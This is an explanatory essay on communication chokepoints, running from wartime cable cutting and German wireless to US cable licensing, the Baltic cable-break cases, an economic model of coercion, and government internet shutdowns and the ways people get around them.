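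Cutting a cable helps an eavesdropper only if the target's next-best route is one they can read. Dewey gained no intelligence by cutting the cable at Manila, because the Spanish had no other fast route for him to tap. In September 1939 Britain again cut Germany's Atlantic cable, but by then shortwave radio carried most long-distance traffic, and a German broadcast reported in the Evening Post's *Cut by Britain* (1939) dismissed the loss. Near the end of the Second World War, a British midget submarine, the XE-4, cut the Japanese cable linking Saigon with Singapore and Hong Kong to force the Japanese to use radio, which was easier to intercept and decipher.

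### What became of Germany's cables

During the war, Britain and France lifted stretches of Germany's Atlantic cables and connected them to their own shores. Under the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, Germany permanently gave up its main overseas cables to the victorious powers and received credit against its reparations only for the privately owned ones.

The victors then argued over how to divide the cables. The United States had helped win the war, but Britain and France held the Atlantic cables and Japan held the Yap station. Winkler writes that American officers had concluded from the war of 1898 that the country would be safe only if it owned its cable connections. The United States won rights at Yap in a 1922 treaty with Japan.

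### Refusing a landing

A government can block a cable without a warship by refusing it permission to land, and the owner cannot undo the refusal by sending a repair crew. In the 1890s Britain refused to let a planned cable between Germany and the United States land there. The German company routed it through the Azores instead and opened the line in 1900. It was one of the cables the *Alert* cut in 1914. The refusal delayed Germany's direct link to America by a few years, but the detour also kept the cable off British soil, where censors could have read its messages.

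The United States gained a firm legal power to refuse cable landings in 1921. Western Union wanted to land a cable at Miami that would connect in Barbados with the lines of a British company, which held a monopoly on part of Brazil's traffic. President Wilson sent warships to stop it. A federal court refused to support him because Congress had not given the president that authority, and Congress then passed the Cable Landing License Act. Since then, landing an international cable in the United States has required a licence. After notice and a hearing, the president may withhold or revoke one to win landing rights for American cables abroad, to protect American interests abroad or to promote national security. The president later delegated the power to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which still needs the State Department's approval to grant or revoke a licence.

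The law originated in a trade dispute with a British monopoly, and it is now used mainly against China. In 2020 Team Telecom, an executive-branch committee that reviews foreign involvement in American telecommunications, advised the FCC to refuse the Hong Kong leg of a cable that Google and Facebook were backing. The companies kept the legs to Taiwan and the Philippines but dropped the one to Hong Kong, so the FCC never had to refuse it.

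In August 2025 the FCC turned such case-by-case decisions into general rules. Its *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) sets a presumption that the FCC will reject any applicant under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a category that covers China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The same presumption applies to any new cable that would land in an adversary country. Existing cables with such ties may stay, but their licence holders must report every year on who owns and operates them.

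The FCC has also extended its licensing inland, to the terminal equipment that turns data into light and back again at each end of a modern cable. In 2025 the commission declined to license the owners and operators of this equipment and ordered a one-time survey to count them. In June 2026 it adopted a licensing requirement for them before carrying out the survey, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*. The new rules also bar cable operators from using major equipment made by companies under adversary control. In return, applicants who meet ten security standards will normally skip Team Telecom's review.

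Much of this is not yet in force, because the FCC published the order, *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules* (2026), in the Federal Register on 27 July with many sections delayed indefinitely.

The purpose of these controls has stayed within the statute, since national security was already a ground for refusal in 1921. But they could be said to show mission creep in the companies they cover, which have grown greatly in number, from those that bring a cable ashore to those that run equipment in a data center miles from the beach. Greenberg Traurig expects the burden to spread further, through leases and supply contracts.

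### Broken cables in the Baltic

Since October 2023, when the anchor of the container ship *Newnew Polar Bear* damaged a gas pipeline and telecom cables in the Gulf of Finland, several ships have broken cables in the Baltic. Governments feared that Russia was sabotaging Europe's infrastructure in ways it could deny. A dragged anchor can break a cable much as the grapnel did in 1898, but it can also do so by accident. In February 2025, Swedish prosecutors decided that the *Vezhen*'s anchor had broken a cable between Sweden and Latvia accidentally, through a combination of weather, faulty equipment and the crew's conduct.

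The tanker *Eagle S*, which flew the flag of the Cook Islands, severed several cables on Christmas Day 2024. A Helsinki court dismissed the case against three of the ship's officers in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The 1884 convention left the punishment of offenders to the country whose flag a ship flew, and the modern law of the sea has a similar rule for accidents.

The appeals court reversed that decision in August 2026, as Martin (2026) reports in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*. It accepted that the anchor might first have dropped by accident. But when the Finnish authorities contacted the ship, the crew falsely told them that both anchors were up and secured. The ship then sailed on about 90 kilometers and cut four more cables. The court ruled that this was no longer an accident, and that the alleged crimes took place in Finland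 because the damage occurred there. The three officers had already left the country.

The first convictions came on 5 November 2026, when the Helsinki District Court sentenced the Russian captain of the cargo ship *Fitburg* to three and a half years in prison and an Azerbaijani crew member to two years and ten months (gCaptain, *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable*, 2026). On 31 December 2025 the ship had dragged its anchor chain along the seabed for about 130 kilometers, crossing nine cables and a gas pipeline and damaging two of the cables (Perälä, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, 2026). The court found that the crew had lowered the anchor in Russian waters and that the two men had acted intentionally. They deny it, and the captain plans to appeal.

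The court found that two sailors acted with intent, but its public statement does not establish that any Russian state body was involved, as the Russian journalist Савенко (2026) points out in *Приговор по делу Fitburg показал, почему каждый обрыв кабеля в Балтике вызывает*. Before the verdict, officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas had told Martin's news service that their governments were increasingly confident the breaks were accidents, not directed by the Kremlin. If it survives the appeal, the *Fitburg* judgment weakens that view for one ship, but no court has yet found that a government ordered any of the breaks.

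## How countries that were cut off built alternatives

After the *Alert* cut Germany's cables in August 1914, Germany could still reach America by wireless because its government had been paying for long-distance stations for years, out of fear of what Britain might do.

### Fear of British cables

Until the 1890s German governments took little interest in undersea cables. They changed their minds around 1900 because Britain refused a landing for the German cable to America after ten years of negotiations, and censored news from South Africa during the Boer War. According to *The Far Eastern Telegraphs* (Ahvenainen, 1981), the great powers learned from the war that they needed their own cables, or a friendly power's, if they wanted secrecy. Germany invested in both cables and wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code by radio.

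German officials worried about what the cables carried as well as who could read it. Newspapers in Germany's African colonies mostly printed reports from Reuters, the British news agency. In 1910 the German government and several colonial companies began subsidising a daily German news service to South-West Africa, but it was only 30 words long. The governor of German East Africa thought the German agency's news was so bad that the agency might as well send nothing. Wireless was expected to carry more words for less money.

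In 1903, with encouragement from Kaiser Wilhelm II and the government, the rival electrical firms Siemens & Halske and AEG founded a joint subsidiary called Telefunken. The navy chose it to equip 90 warships, and Tworek shows that such government contracts brought in 70 to 80 percent of its early revenue. Between 1905 and 1908 Telefunken developed an efficient transmitter for military use. The company used it to break the monopoly that Guglielmo Marconi's firm, based in Britain, had held over radio at sea, according to *The beginnings of radio communication in Germany, 1897-1918*.

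Marconi's monopoly had depended partly on the design of his equipment, which could not exchange messages with Telefunken's. In 1912 a conference in London required all wireless sets to work together, so that ships in trouble could call any station. German fears eased, and the two companies shared patents. The rule removed a chokepoint without anyone building a second network.

### What the Germans got wrong

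Tworek finds that German beliefs about British intentions, some of them mistaken, drove much of this investment. German scholars had already wrongly counted privately owned cables as British state assets. In 1908 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, became convinced without specific evidence that Marconi was planning a worldwide monopoly. In 1911 Berlin received reports of a chain of Marconi stations around the British Empire. Britain did have such a plan, but its government fell out with Marconi over it, and the Admiralty cancelled a contract with him in 1913. The Germans did not know the details of the quarrel.

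Telefunken profited from the alarm. It mapped Marconi's supposed routes alongside a German counter-route, which it offered to build with government subsidies. Some of the fear expressed in the German archives was therefore Telefunken's sales pitch. Marconi later asked the British government for money to fight Telefunken. The German navy's orders for wireless prove little about fear of British cables, because cables cannot reach ships at sea. The stations on land are stronger evidence, because the government paid for a chain of them to serve colonies that contributed only 2.55 percent of Germany's GDP in 1913.

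The Germans were wrong about who owned the cables but right about what Britain would do to them in a war.

### What the stations achieved

By 1914, eleven years after Telefunken was founded, there were wireless stations in all of Germany's main African colonies, at Qingdao in China and on several Pacific islands. Telefunken had also built two on the American east coast.

Germany soon lost its colonial stations. Australian troops captured the one in German New Guinea in September 1914, and British forces took South-West Africa and its towers in 1915. The link to the United States survived, but in early 1915 about a tenth of the transmissions from Nauen never arrived. Messages for South America and East Asia had to go through the American stations, where American censors could stop them.

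In mid-1916 the German government began planning a "world wireless network" on neutral soil, where Britain could not destroy it. Plans changed constantly, but officials settled on about four large stations that could both send and receive, and 14 or 15 smaller ones that could only receive, in Latin America and East Asia. Telefunken would pose as an ordinary private firm while German war funds paid its costs. The War Ministry expected to spend two to three million marks.

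Telefunken had planned to manufacture equipment in the United States, but the US government broke off relations with Germany in February 1917. The company turned to Swedish firms, which were expensive and delivered late. Stations in Java received a trial signal from Nauen in March 1917 but never communicated properly with Germany before the war ended.

In China, Telefunken worked through Sophus Larsen, a Danish engineer it had once employed. Larsen wrote to his siblings in Denmark, who passed his news to Berlin. Because his letters might cross enemy territory, he called the wireless station a "hospital". He put up a receiver, which picked up signals from Nauen in November 1917, and signed a contract with the Chinese government for three stations. The Chinese then demanded proof that he had £500,000. Telefunken hesitated for weeks over incomplete reports. By the time an executive travelled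 to Copenhagen in late April 1918 to transfer the money, Larsen had given up and passed the contract to a Chinese-Japanese company. In 1919 the British government, now worried about Japan, subsidised Marconi to take it over.

The plan failed partly because Germany started it too late. Coordinating agents on three continents required the fast, private communications that the network was supposed to provide.

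### Anyone could listen

Radio was also easier to intercept than cable. An enemy had to tap a cable or control a place where it landed, but anyone with a receiver could pick up a radio signal. According to *100 Years of Wireless Telephony in Germany*, Germany could already send speech by radio when the war began but did not use it because others could listen in. It did send coded telegraph messages by radio, which it thought were more secure than they were, and Britain's Room 40 decoded them. Switching to radio let Germany keep communicating after Britain denied it the use of cables, but Britain could still intercept its messages.

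France first subsidised cables to connect its empire without British help, but by 1908 French firms owned only 9.4 percent of the world's network, against 56.2 percent for British firms, according to Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable*. He calls the French and German cable programmes "a hopeless endeavor", because cables cost too much and British ships could cut them in a war. After the First World War, France invested in radio. By 1923 its long-distance stations had a combined power of 3,150 kilowatts, compared with 700 for the whole British Empire. One of them, at Sainte-Assise, needed 16 towers almost as high as the Eiffel Tower.

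All these stations used long waves, as Marconi's did. In 1924 Marconi showed that short waves could carry messages from England to Australia with a transmitter that cost a twentieth as much as a long-wave one and used a fiftieth of the electricity. The British Post Office's shortwave service charged fourpence a word to Australia, a twelfth of the cable rate, and within six months it had taken 65 percent of the cable traffic to India and Australia. The Eastern group, which owned most of the British cables, announced that it would close. The British government wanted to keep the cables because enemies could not easily overhear them, so it merged the country's cable and radio businesses to let radio subsidise the cables.

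About 25 years after the Boer War, Marconi, whose company the Germans had feared, produced the alternative that finally ended Britain's hold on world communications. Germany's own programme had given it a link to America that cable ships could not cut, but the link was unreliable and open to eavesdroppers.

### What a small rival is worth

Economists can estimate how much a partial alternative like this helps. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses a formula from trade theory to calculate how much a buyer loses when a powerful state cuts off an input, such as payment services.

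The formula has two ingredients. The first, *s*, is the share of the buyer's spending on the input that goes to sources the controlling state can withhold. The second, σ (sigma), is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other sources can replace a lost one. If one source becomes 1 percent dearer relative to another, the buyer uses about σ percent less of it relative to the other. The formula requires σ to be greater than 1. If the controller withholds its supply, the buyer's cost of getting the same amount of the input is multiplied by

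(1 − *s*)^(−1/(σ − 1))

To see where this comes from, let *p* be the price of each source and *a* a weight for how useful it is. The buyer's overall cost of the input, *P*, is given by

*P*^(1 − σ) = sum over all sources of *a* × *p*^(1 − σ)

Each source's share of spending equals its term divided by the sum. When the controller withdraws, its terms disappear, and the sum shrinks to 1 − *s* times its former value. Solving for *P* gives the multiplier.

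For σ = 3 the exponent is −1/2, so the multiplier is 1/√(1 − *s*). If the controller supplies 95 percent, the cost rises to about 4.5 times its old level. At 80 percent it rises to about 2.2 times, and at 50 percent to about 1.4 times. The table also includes the values of σ that Clayton and colleagues use for financial services (1.78) and for goods (6).

| Share the controller can withhold | Finance (σ = 1.78) | σ = 3 | Goods (σ = 6) |
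|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47 times | 4.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 7.9 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

The first small rivals weaken a chokepoint most, because a buyer's cost after a cut-off depends on the supply that remains. If rivals grow from 5 to 20 percent of the market, the remaining supply quadruples and, with σ = 3, the cost multiplier halves to 2.2. If they then gain another 30 points, reaching 50 percent, the multiplier falls only to 1.4.

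The United States and its allies provide more than 80 or 90 percent of many countries' imported financial services. Clayton and colleagues disagree with the argument, common among American policymakers, that a Chinese share of 10 percent would hardly matter. With their figure for finance, a fall in the American-led share from 90 to 80 percent cuts the multiplier from 19 to 8. China would not gain an equivalent hold over the buyer, because losing a supplier with 10 percent of the market would raise the buyer's cost by only about 14 percent.

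These multipliers apply to the cost of one input, so a large multiplier may mean only modest damage overall. If a firm spends 5 percent of its budget on the input whatever the price, and the input's cost is multiplied by 4.5, the firm's total costs rise by about 8 percent. A buyer can also turn to domestic suppliers, an option that Clayton and colleagues include in their full measure.

The share *s* is also easy to get wrong. Headrick puts the British share of the world's cables at 56 percent, while Ahvenainen puts the share that was British or British-owned at about 80 percent. If these were shares of a buyer's spending, the multipliers for σ = 3 would be 1.5 and 2.2. But neither figure measures Germany's exposure in 1914, because the Royal Navy could also cut cables that Britain didn't own. Clayton and colleagues allow for a similar problem by including the supplies of America's allies,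 since Washington may persuade them to join a cut-off.

The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can immediately expand at today's prices, which a company with full order books cannot do. The paper describes its estimates as applying to the medium run, when buyers can rearrange their purchases but cannot build a new industry. Telefunken, for example, needed eleven years to give Germany its colonial stations. In the first weeks after a cut-off, the damage could be much worse than the table suggests.

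It also treats quality as fixed. The weights reflect how useful each source was before the cut-off, but a substitute may turn out worse when the buyer has to rely on it for everything. A German official who compared only the prices of cable and wireless telegrams would have missed the damage done when Room 40 read the wireless ones.

Learning works in the other direction, because a cut-off sends money and customers to rivals, who may improve, while the formula holds σ and the rivals' abilities fixed. The formula also leaves out inventions like shortwave, which made the old shares irrelevant within a few years. The table is therefore most useful for comparing chokepoints at a given moment, and is little help in predicting how long any of them will last.

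### Why overuse drives customers away

The same paper explains why a state that exploits a chokepoint too hard may lose it. Suppose a foreign bank earns 100 a year with access to the dominant state's payment network and 60 without it. The state's power over the bank is the difference, 40. If the state threatens to cut the bank off unless it pays money or drops certain customers, the bank will comply as long as this costs it less than 40.

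If the state demands the full 40, the bank is left with 60, the same as it would earn without access. The bank's government then has nothing to gain from the foreign network and can help the bank only by raising the 60, for instance by subsidising a payment system at home. If the subsidy lifts the bank's fallback income to 70, the bank keeps 70 and the state can extract at most 30.

This response is stronger for payment networks because they improve as more people use them. Every transaction on the foreign network takes one away from the home network, which makes the home network less useful as a fallback. In the simplest version of the model, governments therefore ban the foreign service entirely, and the dominant state has no power over anyone. Each country that leaves can also make the shared network less useful to those who remain, which gives them another reason to leave. Clayton and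 colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". All the other countries end up worse off than if there were no dominant state, because they have replaced one efficient network with many small ones.

The dominant state would do better if it could bind itself never to take more than 10. The bank would then keep 90, its government would have little reason to build a system worth 70, and the dominant state would collect 10 a year instead of nothing. But once other countries depend on its network, the state is tempted to demand the full 40, so its promise has to be hard to break. The paper suggests that international organisations such as the World Trade Organization make such promises hard to break, and that a powerful state can benefit from rules even if they bind nobody else.

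A dominant state can also protect its position by selling at low prices, which attract foreign customers and discourage other countries from developing their own suppliers. The paper suggests this may be a reason for China to subsidise exports of manufactured goods.

The complete break in the simplest model depends on the strong assumptions that the dominant state takes everything it can and that governments can set policy only before it makes its demands. In the more general version, countries only tend to move away from what the dominant state controls. The model also has only one dominant state, so it cannot show what happens when a country can play two off against each other. The paper's figures, which use 2019 trade data, measure how much damage a cut-off could do, not whether countries that suffer coercion go on to diversify.

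China's central bank decided to develop its own payment system in April 2012, a month after SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. That timing fits the theory, and Germany's development of wireless fits it in part. In both cases a government began building after it saw the controller act against someone else. But the model assumes that governments correctly foresee what the dominant state will do, while Germany's government relied on rumour. Britain's quarrel with Marconi was evidence that no worldwide wireless monopoly was coming, but Berlin knew too little about it to be reassured. A state that holds back from using a chokepoint preserves it only if the countries that depend on it can see this restraint and expect it to last.

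## Internet shutdowns

Shortwave radio helped countries that depended on foreign cables, but it did little for people whose own government wanted to cut them off. An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access, or of major communication services, for a particular population or place. Governments mostly impose shutdowns on their own citizens. They rarely need to cut a cable, because they can order internet providers to stop service, and the providers' engineers do so by changing some settings.

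### How a provider cuts people off

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own blocks of numerical addresses. A network's routers continually announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach, and those networks pass the information on. If a provider withdraws its announcements, routers elsewhere lose the path to its customers. A customer's computer may still be able to send messages, but replies cannot reach it.

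Withdrawing routes stops everything, including banking and the government's own websites. To block only some services, a provider can drop traffic to and from listed addresses (packet filtering) or tamper with the domain name system, the directory that translates a site's name into its numerical address. It can also slow traffic until video and photographs no longer load. Togo's authorities slowed traffic this way from 9 a.m. to midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September 2025, according to Rosson and Anthonio, in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (2026), the annual count by the digital-rights group Access Now. Where most people go online by phone, a government can have mobile data switched off in a single district.

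| Method | What the provider does | How easily outsiders detect it | What may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Stops announcing its addresses | Easily, from public routing records | Satellite links, dial-up calls abroad |
| Blocking addresses | Drops traffic to listed addresses | With tests of the connection | Connections relayed through an unlisted address |
| Tampering with names | Gives a false address or none | With tests from inside the country | Another name directory, or a relay |
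| Slowing traffic | Limits speed | With difficulty | Short text messages |
| Switching off mobile data | Disables data in an area | With difficulty if the area is small | Fixed lines, sometimes voice calls |

A government can switch between shutdown methods. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) describes Libya doing so in February 2011. It used traffic from computers infected with the Conficker worm, which constantly probed random addresses. The University of California San Diego recorded the probes that reached a large block of unused addresses. On the night of 19 February, Libya's routes disappeared and the probes from the country stopped. The routes came back about an hour later, but the probes didn't resume until morning. Libya's state provider had apparently set up packet filtering while the routes were withdrawn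 and then restored them, so anyone checking only the routing records would have thought the country was back online.

### Egypt, January 2011

Egypt had 23 million internet users when mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011. A few large companies carried their international traffic, and most of the undersea cables connected to one building, the Ramses Exchange. It housed the state telecoms company's main connection facility and the largest internet exchange point in North Africa or the Middle East.

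Dainotti and colleagues reconstructed the shutdown from public routing records. At 10 p.m. Cairo time on 27 January, the rest of the world could reach 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. Providers withdrew 236 of them over about the next two hours. From 12:12 a.m., roughly 2,500 more disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 1:30 a.m. only 176 remained. Several companies disconnected almost together, which suggests a common order. Vodafone confirmed on its website that it had received instructions to shut down services in parts of the country, as CircleID (2011) reported the next day.

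CircleID also reported that one provider, Noor, seemed unaffected. Dainotti and colleagues, who do not name the companies, describe a provider that kept all 83 of its address blocks and whose customers included the stock exchange and two large banks. Observers guessed that the government had spared it because of these customers. It also went offline on the night of 31 January. On the morning of 2 February, after a shutdown of more than five days, providers restored most routes within half an hour. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

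### State-owned and private providers

Egypt's government needed the cooperation of only a few companies to shut down the internet, and it owned one of them. In *Blocking the Bottleneck*, Freyburg and Garbe (2018) asked whether ownership explains which governments do so. They examined all 33 national elections held between 2014 and 2016 in the sub-Saharan African countries for which they had data. Ten involved a shutdown, a term they also applied to blocked platforms and deliberately slowed connections. For each election they recorded whether the state owned a majority of at least one provider, whether the country was an autocracy, and whether opposition supporters or other non-government actors had committed election violence. They looked for combinations of these conditions that always occurred with a shutdown.

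| Situation | Elections | Shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned provider, autocracy | 6 | 6 |
| State-owned provider, democracy | 14 | 0 |
| No state-owned provider, election violence | 4 | 4 |
| No state-owned provider, no election violence | 9 | 0 |

In Freyburg and Garbe's data, governments that owned an internet provider shut the internet down in 6 of 20 elections, and governments that did not own one did so in 4 of 13, which is nearly the same rate. Ownership seems to affect when governments act. Autocrats with their own provider cut access whether or not there was violence, while governments that depended on private companies did so only in violent elections. These results support a narrower claim than Freyburg and Garbe's conclusion that state ownership makes shutdowns easier for autocracies.

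The perfect sorting is weaker evidence than it looks, because three yes-or-no conditions can separate 33 cases in many ways. Freyburg and Garbe were unsure whether two of the ten shutdowns were linked to the elections, and they coded Gabon as a democracy although other indices did not. The violence measure also covers the weeks after polling day, so some of the violence it counts may have followed the shutdown.

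Private companies usually obeyed. Licences often oblige them to suspend service on request, and a company that refuses may lose its business in the country. In Uganda in 2016 all the major providers blocked social media on polling day, but Vodafone Uganda, which belonged mainly to British and Dutch companies, stayed connected. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that owners based in democracies may have more to lose at home by complying. But European ownership does not guarantee that a company will refuse, since Vodafone's network in Egypt had gone down with the others in 2011.

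### Two counts of the same thing

Access Now counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, its highest total so far, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65, together about half of the total. Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries, followed by protests and political instability with 64. Only 11 were meant to stop cheating in exams.

The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), written with the Venezuelan group Conexión Segura y Libre, reports that exams have become the most prominent reason for shutdowns in recent years. It counts 17 exam shutdowns in 2019, 85 in 2024 and 59 in 2025.

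Much of the gap between Access Now's and the Internet Society's figures comes from how they count exam shutdowns. Access Now counts each exam period once, because the authorities usually make one decision per period. It therefore records six exam shutdowns in Iraq in 2025, although these consisted of 36 nationwide cuts and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. The Internet Society appears to count each cut, and Iraq's 52 would account for most of its 59. Access Now's figure is better for measuring how often governments decide to shut the internet down, while the Internet Society's is better for measuring how often people lose access.

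The sources of evidence also differ. Access Now relies on news reports and personal accounts as well as technical measurements, and it includes 18 shutdowns imposed from outside the country, for example by bombing power stations. The Internet Society grades its cases by whether officials acknowledged them, measurements confirmed them, or neither. Small local shutdowns, common in Myanmar and India, are the hardest to measure from abroad.

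The counting rule also affects how brief shutdowns seem. The Internet Society finds that 70.8 percent of shutdowns lasted a day or less and 95.4 percent ended within 30 days. But a government that cuts service for a few hours on 36 exam days adds 36 short shutdowns to that count, even if its citizens experience one disrupted summer. In Access Now's data, 75 of the 313 shutdowns of 2025 continued into 2026.

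Blocks of particular services can last for years, and those still active at the end of 2025 had a median age of more than 900 days. This median doesn't show how long a new block will typically last, because it leaves out blocks that ended quickly and the blocks it counts are still running. The oldest, China's block of Google, Facebook and other foreign services, is recorded as only 2,556 days old because the Internet Society's records begin on 1 January 2019, after the block started.

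### From emergencies to exams

Governments usually justify shutdowns on grounds of national security or public safety, so using them to prevent cheating in exams is mission creep. The Carnegie Endowment notes that African governments have also cut access during peaceful demonstrations, when no threat seemed imminent. Shutdowns can continue after a change of government. Syria's new authorities cut the internet nationwide during exams in 2025, as the Assad regime had done.

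The rise in recorded exam shutdowns from 17 to 85 probably overstates how quickly they increased. The Internet Society files a case under "government action" when it can't establish a more specific motive, and that category shrank from 119 cases in 2019 to 22 in 2025. Motives are harder to establish for older cases, so some early exam shutdowns may be among the 119. But the number of countries that impose exam shutdowns has also grown, and better record-keeping is less likely to explain that.

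Governments may also copy their neighbours. A country with no recorded shutdown had a 9.5 percent chance of its first in a given year if a country across a land border had a shutdown the year before, and about a 1 percent chance otherwise. The Internet Society cautions that neighbours often share wars and political crises, which could produce the same pattern without any copying.

Blocks of single platforms rose from 58 in 2023 to 77 in 2024 and 94 in 2025. They disrupt the economy less than a blackout because shops and banks stay online, so governments have less reason to lift them. Facebook and WhatsApp were the most frequent targets. The Internet Society's four longest cases, in China, Myanmar, Russia and Iran, are all platform blocks. Russia began blocking social media and critical news sites two days after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the blocks were still in place 1,404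 days later, at the end of 2025.

### Whether shutdowns achieve their aims

Egypt's shutdown of phones and the internet in January 2011 did not stop the protests. *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017) compares the protests in Cairo on 25 January, when phones and the internet worked, with those on 28 January, when they did not. Before the blackout, the protests had stayed around Tahrir Square. On the 28th they broke out all over the city, and by 6 p.m. the police were overwhelmed and the government called in the army.

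Hassanpour's explanation is that cutting long-distance communication shifts protest to neighbourhoods, where committed activists have more influence. Suppose someone will join a protest once a quarter of their contacts have joined. If they have 20 contacts and two are protesting, they stay at home. If a blackout leaves them in touch with only five neighbours, two of whom are protesting, they go out. By the same reasoning, a blackout can also reduce protest, depending on which contacts people lose. If the two protesters live across the city, the blackout cuts them off, and the person stays at home because none of their remaining contacts is protesting.

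The comparison also rests on two days in one city, and much else changed between them. The 28th was a Friday, when people gathered for midday prayers at mosques throughout Cairo, and the protests had been growing for three days. Gerbaudo (2013) also thinks the blackout helped to mobilise Egyptians, and stresses in *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’* that online organising worked alongside contact in the street. Neither account can show how large the crowds would have been with the internet on.

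India offers many more cases, with about half of the world's known shutdowns according to Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019). Rydzak found that shutdowns there were associated with more violent protest, while their effect on peaceful protest was unclear. This may be because a riot needs less coordination than a march. But officials order shutdowns where they expect trouble, so violence might have risen there anyway. *Disconnecting Dissent*, another study of India, acknowledges that this bias may have produced earlier findings of a backlash. It uses a quasi-experimental design to try to isolate differences in shutdowns that do not stem from expected unrest, and still finds that shutdowns increase riots. This is better evidence than a comparison of two days in Cairo, but it covers only riots in one country.

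Indian officials may have ordered some internet shutdowns for reasons other than those they gave. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, found that the locations of shutdowns fit a pattern of targeting political opponents. If that was the aim, a shutdown that fails to reduce unrest may still achieve what officials wanted.

Shutdowns seem more useful for hiding violence and disabling an opposition. *Pulling through elections by pulling the plug* (Garbe, 2023) examines Uganda's election of February 2016, when the government blocked social media on polling day. The main opposition party had planned for ten volunteers at each polling station to photograph the official result forms and send them by WhatsApp to its headquarters for an independent count. Without WhatsApp, the party had to collect paper copies, which took more than two weeks. The deadline for challenging the result in court was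 ten days.

Garbe also combined observers' reports from 195 polling stations with a survey of 2,042 Ugandans. Where opposition support was strong, the estimated chance of violence against voters was 10 percent in areas with high internet access and 2 percent in areas with low access. This fits the idea that the authorities used the blackout to commit violence where people would otherwise have reported it. But the block covered the whole country, so Garbe had no connected area for comparison. Opposition supporters with internet access may also have been more active, and therefore more likely targets even without a blackout. The survey took place three years later, and opposition support and internet access together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in violence.

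The political scientist Anita Gohdes compared daily killings by government forces in Syria's civil war with the timing of nationwide internet blackouts. The forces killed significantly more people during blackouts, especially where they were fighting armed rebels. Gohdes argues that the government timed blackouts to coincide with offensives so that rebels could not communicate and coordinate. The timing does not show that the blackouts caused the extra deaths, since the offensives might have killed as many people with the internet on.

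People can also learn to treat a shutdown as a warning of attack. In January 2025, Myanmar's army cut phone lines and internet in Tamu township while bombing nearby towns. An aid worker told reporters that residents ran for their shelters as soon as the signal dropped.

Shutdowns tend to hide violence only temporarily. During Tanzania's five-day blackout in October 2025, residents filmed the police crackdown on protesters, sent out what footage they could in small batches, and published the rest when the connection returned.

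### VPNs and satellites

The most common way around a block is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server abroad. The local provider can see that the customer is connected to that server but not which sites they visit. A VPN gets around blocks on particular services, but not when the provider has withdrawn its routes, because the server is then unreachable too. Governments respond by blocking the servers' addresses, punishing VPN use, and having app stores remove VPN apps. Iran blocked the Apple and Google app stores in 2022, and Myanmar's military government tightened its VPN restrictions in 2025.

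Satellite internet bypasses local providers. A small dish exchanges signals with satellites in low orbit, which can pass them to a ground station in another country. This is most useful in a total blackout, but it also helps people whom the authorities cut off for other reasons. When Thailand cut internet and electricity to parts of Myanmar to shut down cybercrime compounds, their operators switched to generators and Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX.

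Access Now recorded 14 cut-offs of low-orbit satellite internet in 2025, against four in 2024. Few of them involved the satellites. The authorities went after the dishes and the people who used them:

- Iran made it a crime to buy, sell, import or use unauthorised terminals after its war with Israel in June 2025, with penalties from prison to possibly death for those it accused of spying.
- Syria's communications ministry confiscated Starlink equipment that served more than 5,000 people, and complained about lost revenue as well as security.
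- Chad abruptly demanded permit fees for two refugee camps that had no other internet service, which cut them off for three days.
- In Yemen, the Houthi authorities ordered residents to hand over their terminals.

The rise from four to 14 is less widespread than it sounds, because eight of the cases took place in Myanmar. Six groups imposed them, including resistance forces, who said they were trying to stop people leaking information that the army could use for airstrikes. Part of the increase is also because many more people now have satellite dishes.

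Satellite internet lets users bypass local providers, much as Germany's wireless stations were meant to bypass British cables, and it has a similar weakness. Its signals travel through the open air, so governments can jam them, as Iran did in January 2026. A dish is also easier to find and seize than a VPN on a phone. Users depend on one foreign company instead of many local intermediaries, and that company can withdraw its service or give in to a government's terms.

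### Iran in 2026

Iran used nearly all these methods in one year. The government was already blocking Instagram and many other services when mass protests broke out around the new year. On 8 January 2026 it shut the internet down nationwide. By 12 February a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings in the unrest and was investigating more than 11,730 other cases.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and the Iranian government kept people offline during the war. Amjadi (2026), in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*, wrote in mid-June that the authorities had begun to restore access gradually after an 88-day blackout. That figure probably covers only the wartime shutdown, since a continuous shutdown from 8 January would have reached 88 days in early April. The Internet Society's August study still described the January shutdown as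 ongoing, but reports from inside Iran contradict this. By then Iranians had regained some access, though how much was in question.

At first, Iranian users got back less access than they had before. Users told Habibinia (*This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, 2026) that connections were slower and that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with a VPN. By early September the authorities had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета* (2026), which cites the Iranian news agency Tasnim.

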